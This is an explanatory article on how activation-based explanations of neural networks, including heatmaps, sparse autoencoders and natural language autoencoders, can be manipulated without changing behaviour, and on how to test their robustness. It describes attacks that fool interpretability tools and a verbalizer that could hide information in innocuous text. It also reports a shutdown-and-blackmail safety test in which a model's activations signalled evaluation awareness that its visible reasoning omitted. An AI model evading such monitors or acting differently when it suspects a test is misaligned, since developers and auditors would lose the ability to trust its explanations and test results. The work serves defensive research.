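# How robust activation-based explanations of neural networks are to manipulation

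## Explanations built from activations, and what manipulating one means

A neural network computes its answers using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the answers are good. Anyone with access to the network can inspect every weight and still not learn why it gave a particular answer. Researchers have therefore built methods that turn the intermediate values a network computes on the way to its output, called activations, into something a person can follow, such as a highlighted photograph or a paragraph of English. These are activation-based explanations. How far a developer or an inspector can trust one depends partly on whether somebody could change the explanation without changing the network's behaviour.

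### Layers and activations

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a particular input is called an activation, and each position in that list is a neuron. An activation is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer, which is why the literature talks about "directions" in activation space.

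Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) ran their main experiments in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* on VGG-16, an image classifier. It takes in a photograph as a grid of pixel values and outputs a probability for each category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Its activations are unlabelled numbers that depend on edges and patches of colour in the early layers, and on textures and parts of objects in the deeper ones.

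A language model has more activations to choose from. Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, computing an activation at every layer for every token. Each layer adds its result to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream, so the activation at a given layer holds what the model has computed about the text up to that point. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes the residual stream at layer 24 for a single token and has a second model describe it in words.

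### Five ways to read an activation

A heatmap colours an image according to how much each pixel contributed to the classification. The simplest kind uses only the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes, but others use the activations of the inner layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, giving each neuron a share proportional to its activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the next layer. Grad-CAM takes the activations at one late layer, weights them by their effect on the class score and enlarges the result to cover the image.

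To get a concept vector, a researcher collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and others that do not, runs both sets through the network and finds the direction in activation space that separates the two sets of activations. The TCAV method then measures how far the score for "zebra" rises as the activation moves along that direction. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2023) built concepts this way from a dataset of textures and applied them to ImageNet classifiers. A direction may not stand for only one concept, however. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he added it.

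Pictures of neurons are easier to grasp. A researcher picks a neuron and finds the image that drives its value highest, either by searching existing photographs or by generating one. But some neurons respond to things with no obvious connection. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits the best-known example, a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) also objects that networks spread their representations over many neurons, so explaining neurons one at a time leaves out part of the representation.

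Researchers introduced sparse autoencoders to deal with mixed neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. A person or another model then labels each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, and the explanation is the list of labels for the active features. Cammarata now argues that the field misread its early evidence, much of which came from the image classifier InceptionV1. He says that flaws in InceptionV1's architecture and weak tools made its late layers look more tangled than they had to. If he is right, sparse autoencoders may often be unnecessary, though people still use them widely.

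The newest approach has a language model write the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Its activation verbalizer turns an activation into text, and its activation reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards text that allows a close reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that NLAs use ordinary English in place of a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary, so nobody has to label features afterwards. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) places NLAs in a growing family of activation verbalizers, along with activation oracles, which answer free-form questions about an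 activation.

### What counts as manipulation

Dombrowski and colleagues defined successful manipulation for heatmaps, and their definition applies to other explanations with little change. Let *g* be the network, *h* the explanation method, *x* the original input and *x′* an altered one. The manipulation succeeds if the network's output stays nearly the same (*g(x′)* ≈ *g(x)*), the explanation *h(x′)* is close to a target the attacker chose in advance, and the difference between *x* and *x′* is too small to notice. In their opening example, the target was the text "this explanation was manipulated", and those words appeared in the heatmap for a photograph that looked unaltered.

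Manipulating an explanation means changing it without changing the network's behaviour. Steering the explanation toward a chosen target is more impressive, but reducing it to noise also counts. The attacker can alter the input or, with access to the network, alter an activation directly or retrain the weights. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) retrains the weights and leaves every input unchanged.

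The claim that a manipulation leaves a network's behaviour unchanged is often less strict than it sounds. Dombrowski and colleagues require all the class probabilities to stay nearly constant on the image being tested. *Fairwashing Explanations* goes further and keeps them the same for all data points. In earlier work that inspired it, Heo and colleagues (2019) accepted a very mild drop in accuracy, and *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) also compares its manipulated classifiers with normal ones by accuracy. Equal accuracy is a weak guarantee, because two classifiers that each get 90 of 100 images right may be wrong about entirely different images, and so disagree on 20 of them. A behaviour-preserving change is therefore well defined only when the experimenter states a tolerance and the inputs over which it holds.

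The size of the change to the input also matters because a network can reach the same answer by different routes. Two unrelated photographs of dogs may both get "dog" with a probability of 0.97, but their heatmaps should differ because the dogs are in different places. A large shift in the explanation is suspicious only when the change to the input is tiny, and even then the network's inner computation may have shifted too. The case is clearer when the activations also stay nearly the same. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, report changing which features a sparse autoencoder picks out without notably affecting the activations of the underlying language model, so the fault must lie mostly with the explainer.

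Manipulation in this sense differs from an ordinary adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly and deliberately to make the network give a wrong answer, such as labelling a photograph of a bus an ostrich. An attacker can find both by the same kind of numerical search over pixels, but the adversarial example has to change the output, while the manipulation has to change the explanation and leave the output alone. A person who knows what a bus looks like can see that "ostrich" is wrong, but someone who checks only the network's outputs won't notice a manipulated explanation. If an explanation changes along with the answer in an adversarial example, it may be working as it should.

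Explanations can also be wrong when nobody has interfered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call one form of this error "confabulation". For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers find that such claims tend to fit the text's theme but get details wrong. Confabulation is a good reason for caution, but it is a different problem from manipulation, and its rate on ordinary inputs puts no limit on the errors that somebody could produce on purpose.

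### Robustness, faithfulness and transparency

An explanation is more robust the less it can be altered by changes of a given size that preserve the network's behaviour. Suppose a classifier for skin photographs flags a mole as malignant, with a heatmap centred on the mole's ragged edge. Someone then alters the pixels too slightly for the eye to detect. The classifier still reports malignancy with the same probability, but the heatmap now highlights a ruler beside the mole. The explanation is not robust, regardless of which heatmap is better.

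An explanation's robustness depends on the network as well as the explanation method. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) altered the networks, for instance with weight decay (a training penalty on large weights), rather than proposing a new explanation method. It reports that every explanation method it applied became harder to manipulate. A robustness figure measured on one network therefore may not hold for another.

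Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes, and a robust explanation can be completely unfaithful. Suppose a bank's model refuses loans mainly by postcode, and an explainer takes its activations as input and outputs, for every refusal, "the applicant's debts are high relative to income". This explanation stays the same under small changes to the application or to the model's weights, but it is false. A method that ignored its input would get the best possible score on a robustness test, so robustness cannot be the only property tested.

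For real networks, no one has an equivalent of the bank's true rule to compare explanations against. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, says that because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, the developers cannot check the text directly, so they count an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. But a false explanation can also lead to an accurate reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA that started its training from entirely implausible statements. It reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as normal NLAs, although 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible.

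Authors also mean different things by "faithfulness". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges it one claim at a time and explicitly excludes whether an explanation describes what the model does with the information. This narrower sense is easier to test, but an auditor usually needs the wider one, because every claim in an explanation can be true of the text the model read while the explanation still omits the reason for the answer.

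Transparency is how far a human can recover, from the plain meaning of an explanation, the information it carries about the network. A hypothetical verbalizer might write "a harbour at dusk, with bells" whenever the model's activation marks a conversation as a test, and "a harbour at noon" whenever it does not. A reconstructor that has learned this code can rebuild the activation almost exactly. The text carries the information, and may do so very stably, but a reader who takes the words at face value cannot tell whether the activation marks a test. The training objective for NLAs allows this because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, it does not require the text to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. They rely on how they initialise the two models, and on a penalty during training, to keep the English interpretable.

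### Who relies on these explanations

Developers use these explanations to find faults before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. NLA explanations suggested that the model was treating Russian as the user's first language, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to malformed training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. A manipulated explanation here might have wasted a few weeks of some engineers' time.

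An explanation matters more when it affects whether developers can trust a safety test. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a scenario in which Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and has the means to blackmail him. The model declined, and its visible reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be staged, but the NLA text included the phrase "safety evaluation context". That phrase gives a developer reason to discount the refusal as evidence of how the model would act outside a test. If someone had manipulated the explanation to remove the phrase, the developer would accept the refusal as good evidence and might release the model because of it.

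Auditors examine models that other people built. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that reading individual neurons helps an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that have gone through further training. But a model's owner controls its weights and may well know which tools the auditor will use. Changes to the weights are therefore more worrying for an auditor than changes to the input, and an auditor who misses one would report no problems in a model with a hidden fault.

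Regulators and the people affected by automated decisions are even further removed from the network. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys work in which researchers deliberately made a discriminatory model appear fair under two popular explanation methods, SHAP and LIME. Both methods use inputs and outputs rather than activations, so the result does not transfer directly to activation-based explanations. But the harm would be of the same kind, since a lender could meet a legal duty to explain its decisions while still refusing people for an illegal reason.

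Two remedies look promising. One is to draw the explanation from several activations, at neighbouring tokens or at different layers, so that an attacker has to change all of them consistently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA output in a somewhat similar way, since they find that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across adjacent tokens. However, several activations from the same network may all mislead in the same way. The other remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions before explaining anything, so that changes along the discarded directions cannot affect the result. Principal component analysis, the standard tool, keeps the directions along which activations vary most. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) instead keeps those that matter most to the prediction, because the prediction may not depend on everything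 that varies in the activations. With either method, the discarded directions may be the ones that held the hidden behaviour.

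## Why an explanation can change while behaviour does not

An activation in a modern network has thousands of dimensions, and the behaviour an inspector is checking usually depends on only some of them. The method or model that turns the activation into an explanation (the explainer) may depend on others. Anyone who can shift the activation in a direction that affects the explainer but not the output can change the explanation without changing the behaviour.

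### A linear example

Suppose a network has activation *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃) and output *w·a*, the sum of the products of matching entries. If *w* = (1, 0, 0), the output is *a*₁. The explainer reports *u·a*, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), as the strength of some concept, say stripes. For *a* = (2, 1, 5), the output is 2 and the explainer's reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If *a*₂ falls by 2.5, to −1.5, the output is still 2, but the reading becomes 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1.5) = 0, which indicates no stripes.

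More generally, let an attacker add a change *δ* of length at most *ε*. The output stays fixed only if *w·δ* = 0, which here means that *δ*₁ = 0. The reading then moves by 0.8*δ*₂, so the attacker does best by putting the whole length into the second neuron, which moves the reading by 0.8*ε*. For any other *w* and *u*, take away the part of *u* that is parallel to *w*:

*u*⊥ = *u* − ((*u·w*) / (*w·w*)) *w*

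The reading can change by at most *ε* times the length of *u*⊥. Because *δ* is perpendicular to *w*, only *u*⊥ contributes to *u·δ*, and this product is largest when *δ* points the same way as *u*⊥.

If *u* is parallel to *w*, then *u*⊥ is zero and the attacker cannot change the reading without changing the output. But the reading is then the output multiplied by a constant, so the inspector could have looked at the output instead. In this linear setting, any explanation that gives information beyond the output can be manipulated to some extent.

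Experiments usually let the output change slightly, which allows the attacker to move the reading further. If the output may shift by up to *τ*, where *τ* is below 0.6*ε*, the reading can move by up to 0.6*τ* + 0.8√(*ε*² − *τ*²). With *ε* = 1 and *τ* = 0.1, that is about 0.86, compared with 0.8 when the output must stay fixed.

A real network has many outputs, each with its own *w*, and the attacker's change has to be orthogonal to all of them. The directions that remain form the null space, whose dimension is the activation's dimension minus the number of linearly independent *w*'s. The null space can be very large when the test covers only a few outputs. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) considers a language model choosing between four answers. At the model's final step, small changes affect the scores of those answers through at most four dimensions, out of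 between 2,047 and 4,095 in the models it covers. Changes along the other dimensions can still alter the probability of every other word, so they preserve behaviour only when it is measured by the chosen answer alone.

### Why a heatmap can swing

In a nonlinear network, *w* is no longer constant. The output is sensitive to different directions at different inputs, and a gradient heatmap shows this local sensitivity. For example, a small classifier built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, can output the larger of two pixel values. At (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the heatmap attributes the output entirely to the first pixel. Changing each pixel by 0.01, to (0.99, 1.00), leaves the output at 1 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), so the heatmap now attributes it entirely to the second.

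Dombrowski and colleagues explained the general case with geometry. The inputs that give the same output as *x* form a surface, *S*, and the gradient at each point of *S* is perpendicular to it. Similarly, the steepest way up a hill is at right angles to the contour line, so a walker who follows a contour round a sharp ridge stays at the same height while the uphill direction changes. The attacker moves an image along *S*, looking for places where *S* bends sharply. In a ReLU network, *S* consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and the gradient changes abruptly at every kink.

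They proved a limit on this swing for networks built from a smoother unit, the softplus:

softplus(*z*) = (1/*β*) log(1 + exp(*βz*))

The number *β* sets how sharply the unit bends near zero, and as *β* grows the softplus approaches the ReLU. For two nearby inputs *p* and *p*₀ on the same surface *S*, the theorem gives

‖*h*(*p*) − *h*(*p*₀)‖ ≤ |*λ*max| · *d*(*p*, *p*₀) ≤ *βC* · *d*(*p*, *p*₀)

Here *h* is the gradient rescaled to length 1, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The distance *d*(*p*, *p*₀) is the length of the shortest path on *S* between the two inputs. The curvature *λ*max is the fastest rate at which the perpendicular to *S* turns as one moves along *S* within the neighbourhood. *C* is a positive constant that depends on the network's weights. The theorem also assumes that the nearby part of *S* is connected and that the gradient there never shrinks below some fixed length.

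The distance along *S* can be much greater than the straight-line distance. In the two-pixel classifier, the inputs are 0.014 apart in a straight line and 0.02 apart along *S*, because the path must go round the corner at (1, 1). On a surface with many folds, two images that look identical may be far apart along *S*.

The bound is a weak guarantee. Two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2, so the theorem rules nothing out unless *βC* · *d* is below 2, and *C* grows with the product of the weight sizes across the layers. For an actual ReLU network, *β* is infinite, so the theorem sets no limit. The theorem is useful mainly because it identifies *β* and the weights as the quantities to reduce.

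### The attack on VGG-16, and smoothing as a remedy

To produce a manipulated image *x′*, Dombrowski and colleagues start from the original *x* and adjust its pixels step by step to reduce the sum

‖*h*(*x′*) − *hᵗ*‖² + *γ*‖*g*(*x′*) − *g*(*x*)‖²

where *hᵗ* is the target heatmap, *g* is the network, and *γ* sets how much the search cares about keeping the output constant. The search needs to know how the heatmap responds to each pixel, which for a gradient heatmap is a second derivative, and in a ReLU network the second derivative is zero almost everywhere. They therefore searched on a softplus copy of the network and then tested the finished image on the original.

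They ran the attack on 100 randomly selected images for each of six heatmap methods. The target in each run was the heatmap of a second random image, so a photograph of a dog might have to produce the heatmap of a cat. The manipulated heatmaps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. They got comparable results on three other architectures (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121) and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. The theorem covers only the plain gradient, but the attack also worked on layer-wise relevance propagation.

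Their remedy, *β*-smoothing, changes only how the heatmap is computed, not the classifier. The inspector copies the network, replaces each ReLU in the copy with a softplus whose *β* is around 1, and computes the heatmap on the copy. As *β* falls, the heatmap of a manipulated image becomes more like the original image's heatmap. An older method, SmoothGrad, achieves a similar effect by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. They proved that for a one-layer network the two methods agree in the limit of infinitely many noisy copies, if the noise has a particular bell-shaped distribution. *β*-smoothing takes less computation because it needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

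An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed heatmap directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this and found that the heatmaps matched their targets less closely, even though the changes to the images were as visible as before or slightly more so. Smoothing made the attack harder, but they don't claim it made the attack impossible.

### Training a network that bends less

A year later, several of the same researchers moved the remedy into training. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* also gives a more general bound, which no longer requires the output to stay exactly constant:

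‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x′*)‖ ≤ *H*\* · *L*

This time *h* is the gradient without rescaling, *L* is the length of any path from *x* to *x′*, and *H*\* is an upper limit on the size of the Hessian. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which shows how each entry of the gradient changes with each pixel. A straight line is one such path, so *L* can be the size of the change to the image.

The researchers try three ways of making the Hessian small. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and the upper bound on the Hessian depends on their product across layers. Using softplus units during training, as well as for the explanation, caps each unit's second derivative at *β*/4. The most direct way is to add the size of the Hessian to the training loss. Computing that size exactly would take one backward pass per pixel, so the researchers estimate it from random vectors.

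They tested the result on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise to each test image and correlating the heatmaps from before and after, where 1 means no change. The correlation for the plain gradient rose from 0.32 in an ordinary network to 0.73 in one trained with all three measures. It rose from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation. All three measures reduce accuracy if applied too strongly. Strong weight decay reduced it most, though moderate weight decay improved it.

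Random noise is a much less demanding test than an attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and in a linear model a random change typically moves the reading about one fifty-fifth as far as the worst change of the same length (the square root of 3,072 is about 55). Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation reach a correlation of 0.91 under noise without any protection, yet the 2019 attack had already steered heatmaps of this kind to chosen targets on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The improvement from 0.32 to 0.73 is good evidence that flatter networks have steadier gradients, but little evidence of how they would fare against an attacker.

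### What later work made of the remedies

Later researchers have largely accepted this account. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of heatmap-style methods, treats it as well documented that an attacker can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the prediction. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) rederives the curvature argument for a one-layer model and uses it to justify training on adversarial examples while smoothing the network's inner feature maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) shows that the softplus defence also follows from a different theory that treats explaining a network as analysing a game.

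Smoothing only the explanation has worked less well. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average the heatmap over all inputs within a radius *r* of the image and prove a lower limit on how similar the averaged heatmaps stay under any change to the image up to a given size. Unlike the 2019 theorem, their proof applies to ordinary ReLU networks, because it needs neither softplus units nor second derivatives. However, they point out that the guarantee improves as *r* grows, and that with an infinite radius every image gets the same heatmap.

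Their experiments suggest that changing the network protects explanations far more than smoothing does. They measured the share of a heatmap's most important pixels that remained among the most important after an attack. On a standard network, smoothing raised this share from 0.34 to 0.39 for gradient heatmaps and from 0.47 to 0.53 for integrated gradients. On a network trained to keep its explanations stable, the share was about 0.84 for both methods, with or without smoothing. On two other networks with robust training, smoothing lowered the share by a few hundredths.

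Smoothing can also make an explanation less faithful. In the two-pixel classifier at (1.00, 0.99), the second pixel has no effect on the output unless it rises past the first. A softplus copy with *β* = 10 still gives the second pixel about 48% of the credit there, and about 52% at (0.99, 1.00). The smoothed heatmap therefore hardly changes between the two points, but at both it describes the copy better than it describes the classifier. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that smoothing methods in effect explain a substitute model, and they define and measure the "explanation gap" between the substitute and the original. They also note that a jagged heatmap may be accurate, because ReLU networks sometimes do rely on individual pixels. Training the network itself to be smoother avoids this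 gap because the explanation then describes the network in use, but an auditor who receives a finished model can't retrain it.

### Directions that language models barely use

Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders take an activation as input, so their robustness depends on which directions an attacker can shift the activation in without disturbing the model's output. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments that were not about manipulating explanations.

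Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, apply the null-space argument to steering vectors, which researchers add to an activation to make a model more formal or polite, for example. For small changes to the activation, a table of slopes called the Jacobian determines how the model's output scores change. Any direction that the Jacobian maps to zero can be added to the steering vector without changing the output, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. To test this, they added random directions at right angles to each steering vector in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and had classifiers score the generated text for five traits. The average difference in scores was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, both below 0.2, the usual threshold for a negligible effect.

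That result is weaker than it looks, because the model's outputs changed considerably even though the text was about as formal as before. Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured the raw scores the model gives to every possible next token. In Qwen, adding the random direction shifted these scores by 41 units for formality and 118 for truthfulness, about as much as the steering vector itself had (44 and 113). In another of their tests, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

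Their estimate that 86% to 94% of the activation space is inert is also doubtful. They counted the directions along which activations varied over 200 prompts and treated all the others as having no effect. If each prompt contributes one activation, 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 directions. The method must therefore count at least 95% of a 4,096-dimensional space as inert, and at least 90% of a 2,048-dimensional one, even without a cut-off for small variation.

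Venkatesh and Kurapath count 57 to 63 active directions out of 4,096 in Llama, which would leave more than 98% of its space empty. The percentages they publish are lower than these counts imply. A direction along which activations seldom vary may also still affect the output strongly, and they acknowledge that they did not check this directly.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) also found that a model's wording can change while its behaviour stays nearly the same. The experimenters removed a random direction from the activations at all 80 layers of a model and counted how many of 50 responses still showed the studied behaviour. The count fell from 21 to 19 in one run and stayed at 23 in the other, but the wording changed in 42 and 44 of the responses, respectively. Someone who checked only for the behaviour would therefore think the removal was harmless and miss a change that comparing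 the texts would reveal.

Other experiments use a stricter test, comparing the model's probabilities for the next token. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that completely randomising a subspace of about four dimensions at one early layer gave a divergence of 0.052 nats. Even a divergence that small allows up to about 16% of the probability to move to different tokens. Halving the activation along thousands of other dimensions gave almost the same figure, 0.047. Each of those dimensions has very little effect, but the effects add up, so an attacker can't change them all without affecting the model's output.

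Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, tried to separate the directions that carry meaning from those that carry only wording. For each of 1,400 groups of sentences, they looked for directions along which the activation changes a lot when the meaning changes and very little under paraphrase. They then replaced that part of one sentence's activation with the same part from another sentence. Across nine models, the output diverged by only 0.034 to 0.052 when the other sentence was a paraphrase, and by about 0.98 when it was unrelated. The large effect of unrelated sentences shows that the model depends heavily on these directions. Paraphrases have little effect because their values there are similar. The remainder of the activation was meant to hold only wording, so it was the part most likely to have no effect on the output, but swapping it between paraphrases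 also shifted the output noticeably.

Later layers can also dampen a change. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes "activation plateaus", regions around ordinary activations where small changes have little effect on later layers, and reports that the plateaus are flatter when measured at later layers. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), researchers added a vector to the residual stream and tracked its effect through the layers. The effect shrank exponentially, and the activations moved back towards their original direction. An explainer applied to the layer where the vector was added would receive the full change, even though much of it disappeared within a few layers.

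Language models therefore have many directions in which an attacker can make sizeable changes without altering a coarse measure of behaviour, such as politeness or a choice between four answers. None of these experiments found a large space of directions with no effect on the next-token probabilities, which is unsurprising in a trained network. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) notes that exact null spaces are fragile in learned matrices, and so counts a direction as ignored when its contribution falls below a chosen threshold. How much an attacker can change depends heavily on where the inspector sets such a threshold.

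The experiments also do not test whether the explainer responds to a neutral direction, and the direction is useful to an attacker only if it does. There is good reason to expect that many explainers do respond, because training a natural language autoencoder for close reconstruction favours whatever varies most in the activation, whether or not the output depends on it.

### What the bounds leave out

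The curvature bounds compare two inputs to one fixed network, so they don't limit how much an explanation can change when someone changes the weights. Suppose that in the linear example *a*₃ is zero for all real data. The model's owner can change *w* from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 50) without changing any output on that data, but a gradient explanation now gives nearly all the credit to *a*₃. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* bases its attack on this freedom to change the weights, which exists because real data occupies only a small part of the space on which a network is defined. Even a network that is very smooth at every input can give misleading gradients if its owner trained it to.

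Some changes to the weights preserve the output on every possible input. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix *A* and the next layer's weights by the inverse of *A*, so that the two cancel. The simplest case is reordering the neurons in a layer and reordering the next layer's weights to match. The network's output stays the same, but a sparse autoencoder trained on the old order would now produce nonsense. An auditor can avoid this problem by training the explainer on the final weights, which is a reason not to rely on one from an earlier version of the model.

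Explainers that are themselves learned models fall outside the bounds for a different reason. A gradient heatmap follows from the network by a fixed formula, so a network with less curvature gives a more stable heatmap. A sparse autoencoder or an activation verbalizer has its own weights and curvature, which smoothing the network does not change. A verbalizer also writes one token at a time, and each token affects the ones after it, so a tiny change in the activation that changes one word can alter the rest of the explanation.

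The explanation can change even when the network, its activations and its outputs are exactly the same. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, two NLAs were trained to explain the same network and differed only in the text they first learned from, which was implausible for one and normal for the other. Both left about 30% of the variance in the activations unexplained, but the normal one's claims were plausible about ten times as often. Because the underlying network was the same for both, limiting its curvature could not have kept their explanations close together.

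## How to set up a test of robustness

Two evaluators can test the same explainer and reach opposite conclusions if they allow different things to change or define "the same behaviour" differently. In the linear example, only the activation varied and a single number represented behaviour. A test on a real network involves more choices, which the evaluator has to make before seeing the results.

### What may vary

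Changing the input is the most realistic choice, because anyone who can send the network text or pictures can do it, such as a customer writing to a chatbot or someone who plants a sentence on a web page that a model will read. Li and colleagues changed the input to test sparse autoencoders, partly because an adversary can edit a prompt far more easily than an activation. They measured the size of an edit by the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, and allowed only one. This measure assumes that small edits make small differences to meaning. That is usually true, but replacing one word turns "the scan is now clear" into "the scan is not clear", and the explanation should then change too.

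A test that edits activations directly models an adversary who controls the software while the network is running and can change the values passed between layers. Few adversaries have that access, and one who did could replace the text of the explanation instead. This test also makes the strongest assumption about what an adversary can do, because the evaluator can choose any vector, including ones that no prompt would produce. An explainer that fails it may therefore still be safe in practice.

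Passing is more informative, since an input can affect an activation verbalizer only through the activation the verbalizer receives, but the result does not fully carry over to inputs. A changed prompt can shift that activation and also change the activations at other tokens, which can cancel the shift's effect on the output. The prompt may therefore preserve behaviour when the same shift in that activation alone would not.

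Letting several activations vary together covers that case and also models an adversary who can coordinate changes across tokens or layers. The evaluator has to test the edits in combination. Hewitt found two steering vectors that each pushed a model towards a different task but, when added together, pushed it towards an unrelated third task.

He also found that a single vector had four different effects at four strengths, which is a good reason to test edits at several sizes and to report each size as a fraction of the activation's length. Some explainers ignore length. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) rescales every activation to length 1 before passing it to the verbalizer, so doubling an activation can't change the explanation, even if it changes what the model does.

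A test that changes the model's weights simulates an owner who wants to mislead an auditor. The evaluator has to state on which inputs the model's behaviour must stay the same, and whether the test retrains the explainer after the weights change. The test should retrain it if the auditor always trains a new explainer.

### What must stay fixed

The loosest common criterion for unchanged behaviour is that the network gives the same answer. Suppose a network chooses between "yes" and "no", and an edit lowers its probability of answering "yes" from 0.90 to 0.60. The answer is still "yes", but the network is much less confident. If the explanation changes from "the evidence is clear" to "the evidence is mixed", it correctly reflects that drop in confidence. A test that checks only the answer would count this as a successful manipulation, and so overstate how fragile the explanation is.

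The KL divergence takes all the probabilities into account. If the original probabilities are *pᵢ* and the altered ones are *qᵢ*, then

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The edit above gives 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.226 nats. An edit that only lowered "yes" to 0.88 would give 0.002, so a limit of 0.01 nats would admit the second edit and exclude the first. The order matters too. Swapping *P* and *Q* in the first case gives 0.311, so an evaluator should report which way round the calculation went.

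The divergence can be small even when a model's behavior changes in an important way. If the probability that a model deletes a file rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the divergence is only 0.007 nats, although the deletion is ten times as likely. An evaluator who cares about a rare action should set a separate limit on how much its probability may change.

Checking only the next token can also miss much of an edit's effect, because later tokens also depend on the edited activation. Divergences add up over a reply, so an average of 0.01 nats per token, measured over replies from the original model, comes to 2 nats after 200 tokens. Comparing whole replies is therefore better for a chatbot, though it takes much more compute because the model has to generate many replies for each edit.

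Evaluators can also set too strict a criterion for which edits count. If hardly any edits meet it, the explainer will look robust because it has barely been tested. A report should always give the number of edits that qualified.

### Equal outputs from different computations

Neural networks can produce the same output in different ways. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models may behave identically although one reasons soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts. A single network can also reach the same output through a different internal process when its input changes. Zhang and McMillan (2025) call this "pathway rerouting" in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* and found a way to produce it on purpose.

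Zhang and McMillan started from the insertion test, a standard way to grade heatmaps. The evaluator begins with a blank image, adds back the original pixels starting with those the heatmap ranks as most important, and averages the classifier's probability for the correct class over the steps. A good heatmap should score highly because the important pixels return early. Zhang and McMillan built heatmaps by optimising this score directly. On ImageNet, these heatmaps scored 0.849 for the classifier ResNet50, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method they tested.

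The researchers looked at the channels in a late layer of the network to find out how the partial images produced such high probabilities. A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. For each original image, they switched off the channels that mattered most to its classification, one at a time, until the probability of the class fell by half. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off.

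The optimised heatmaps kept 82% of their scores on ResNet50 and 79% on VGG16, while the other methods in the main comparison kept only 38% to 46% on ResNet50 and 36% to 42% on VGG16. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels in VGG16 made almost no difference to any method, so the losses came from removing those particular channels. The network evidently got the right answer on the partial images largely by using features it had not depended on for the full image.

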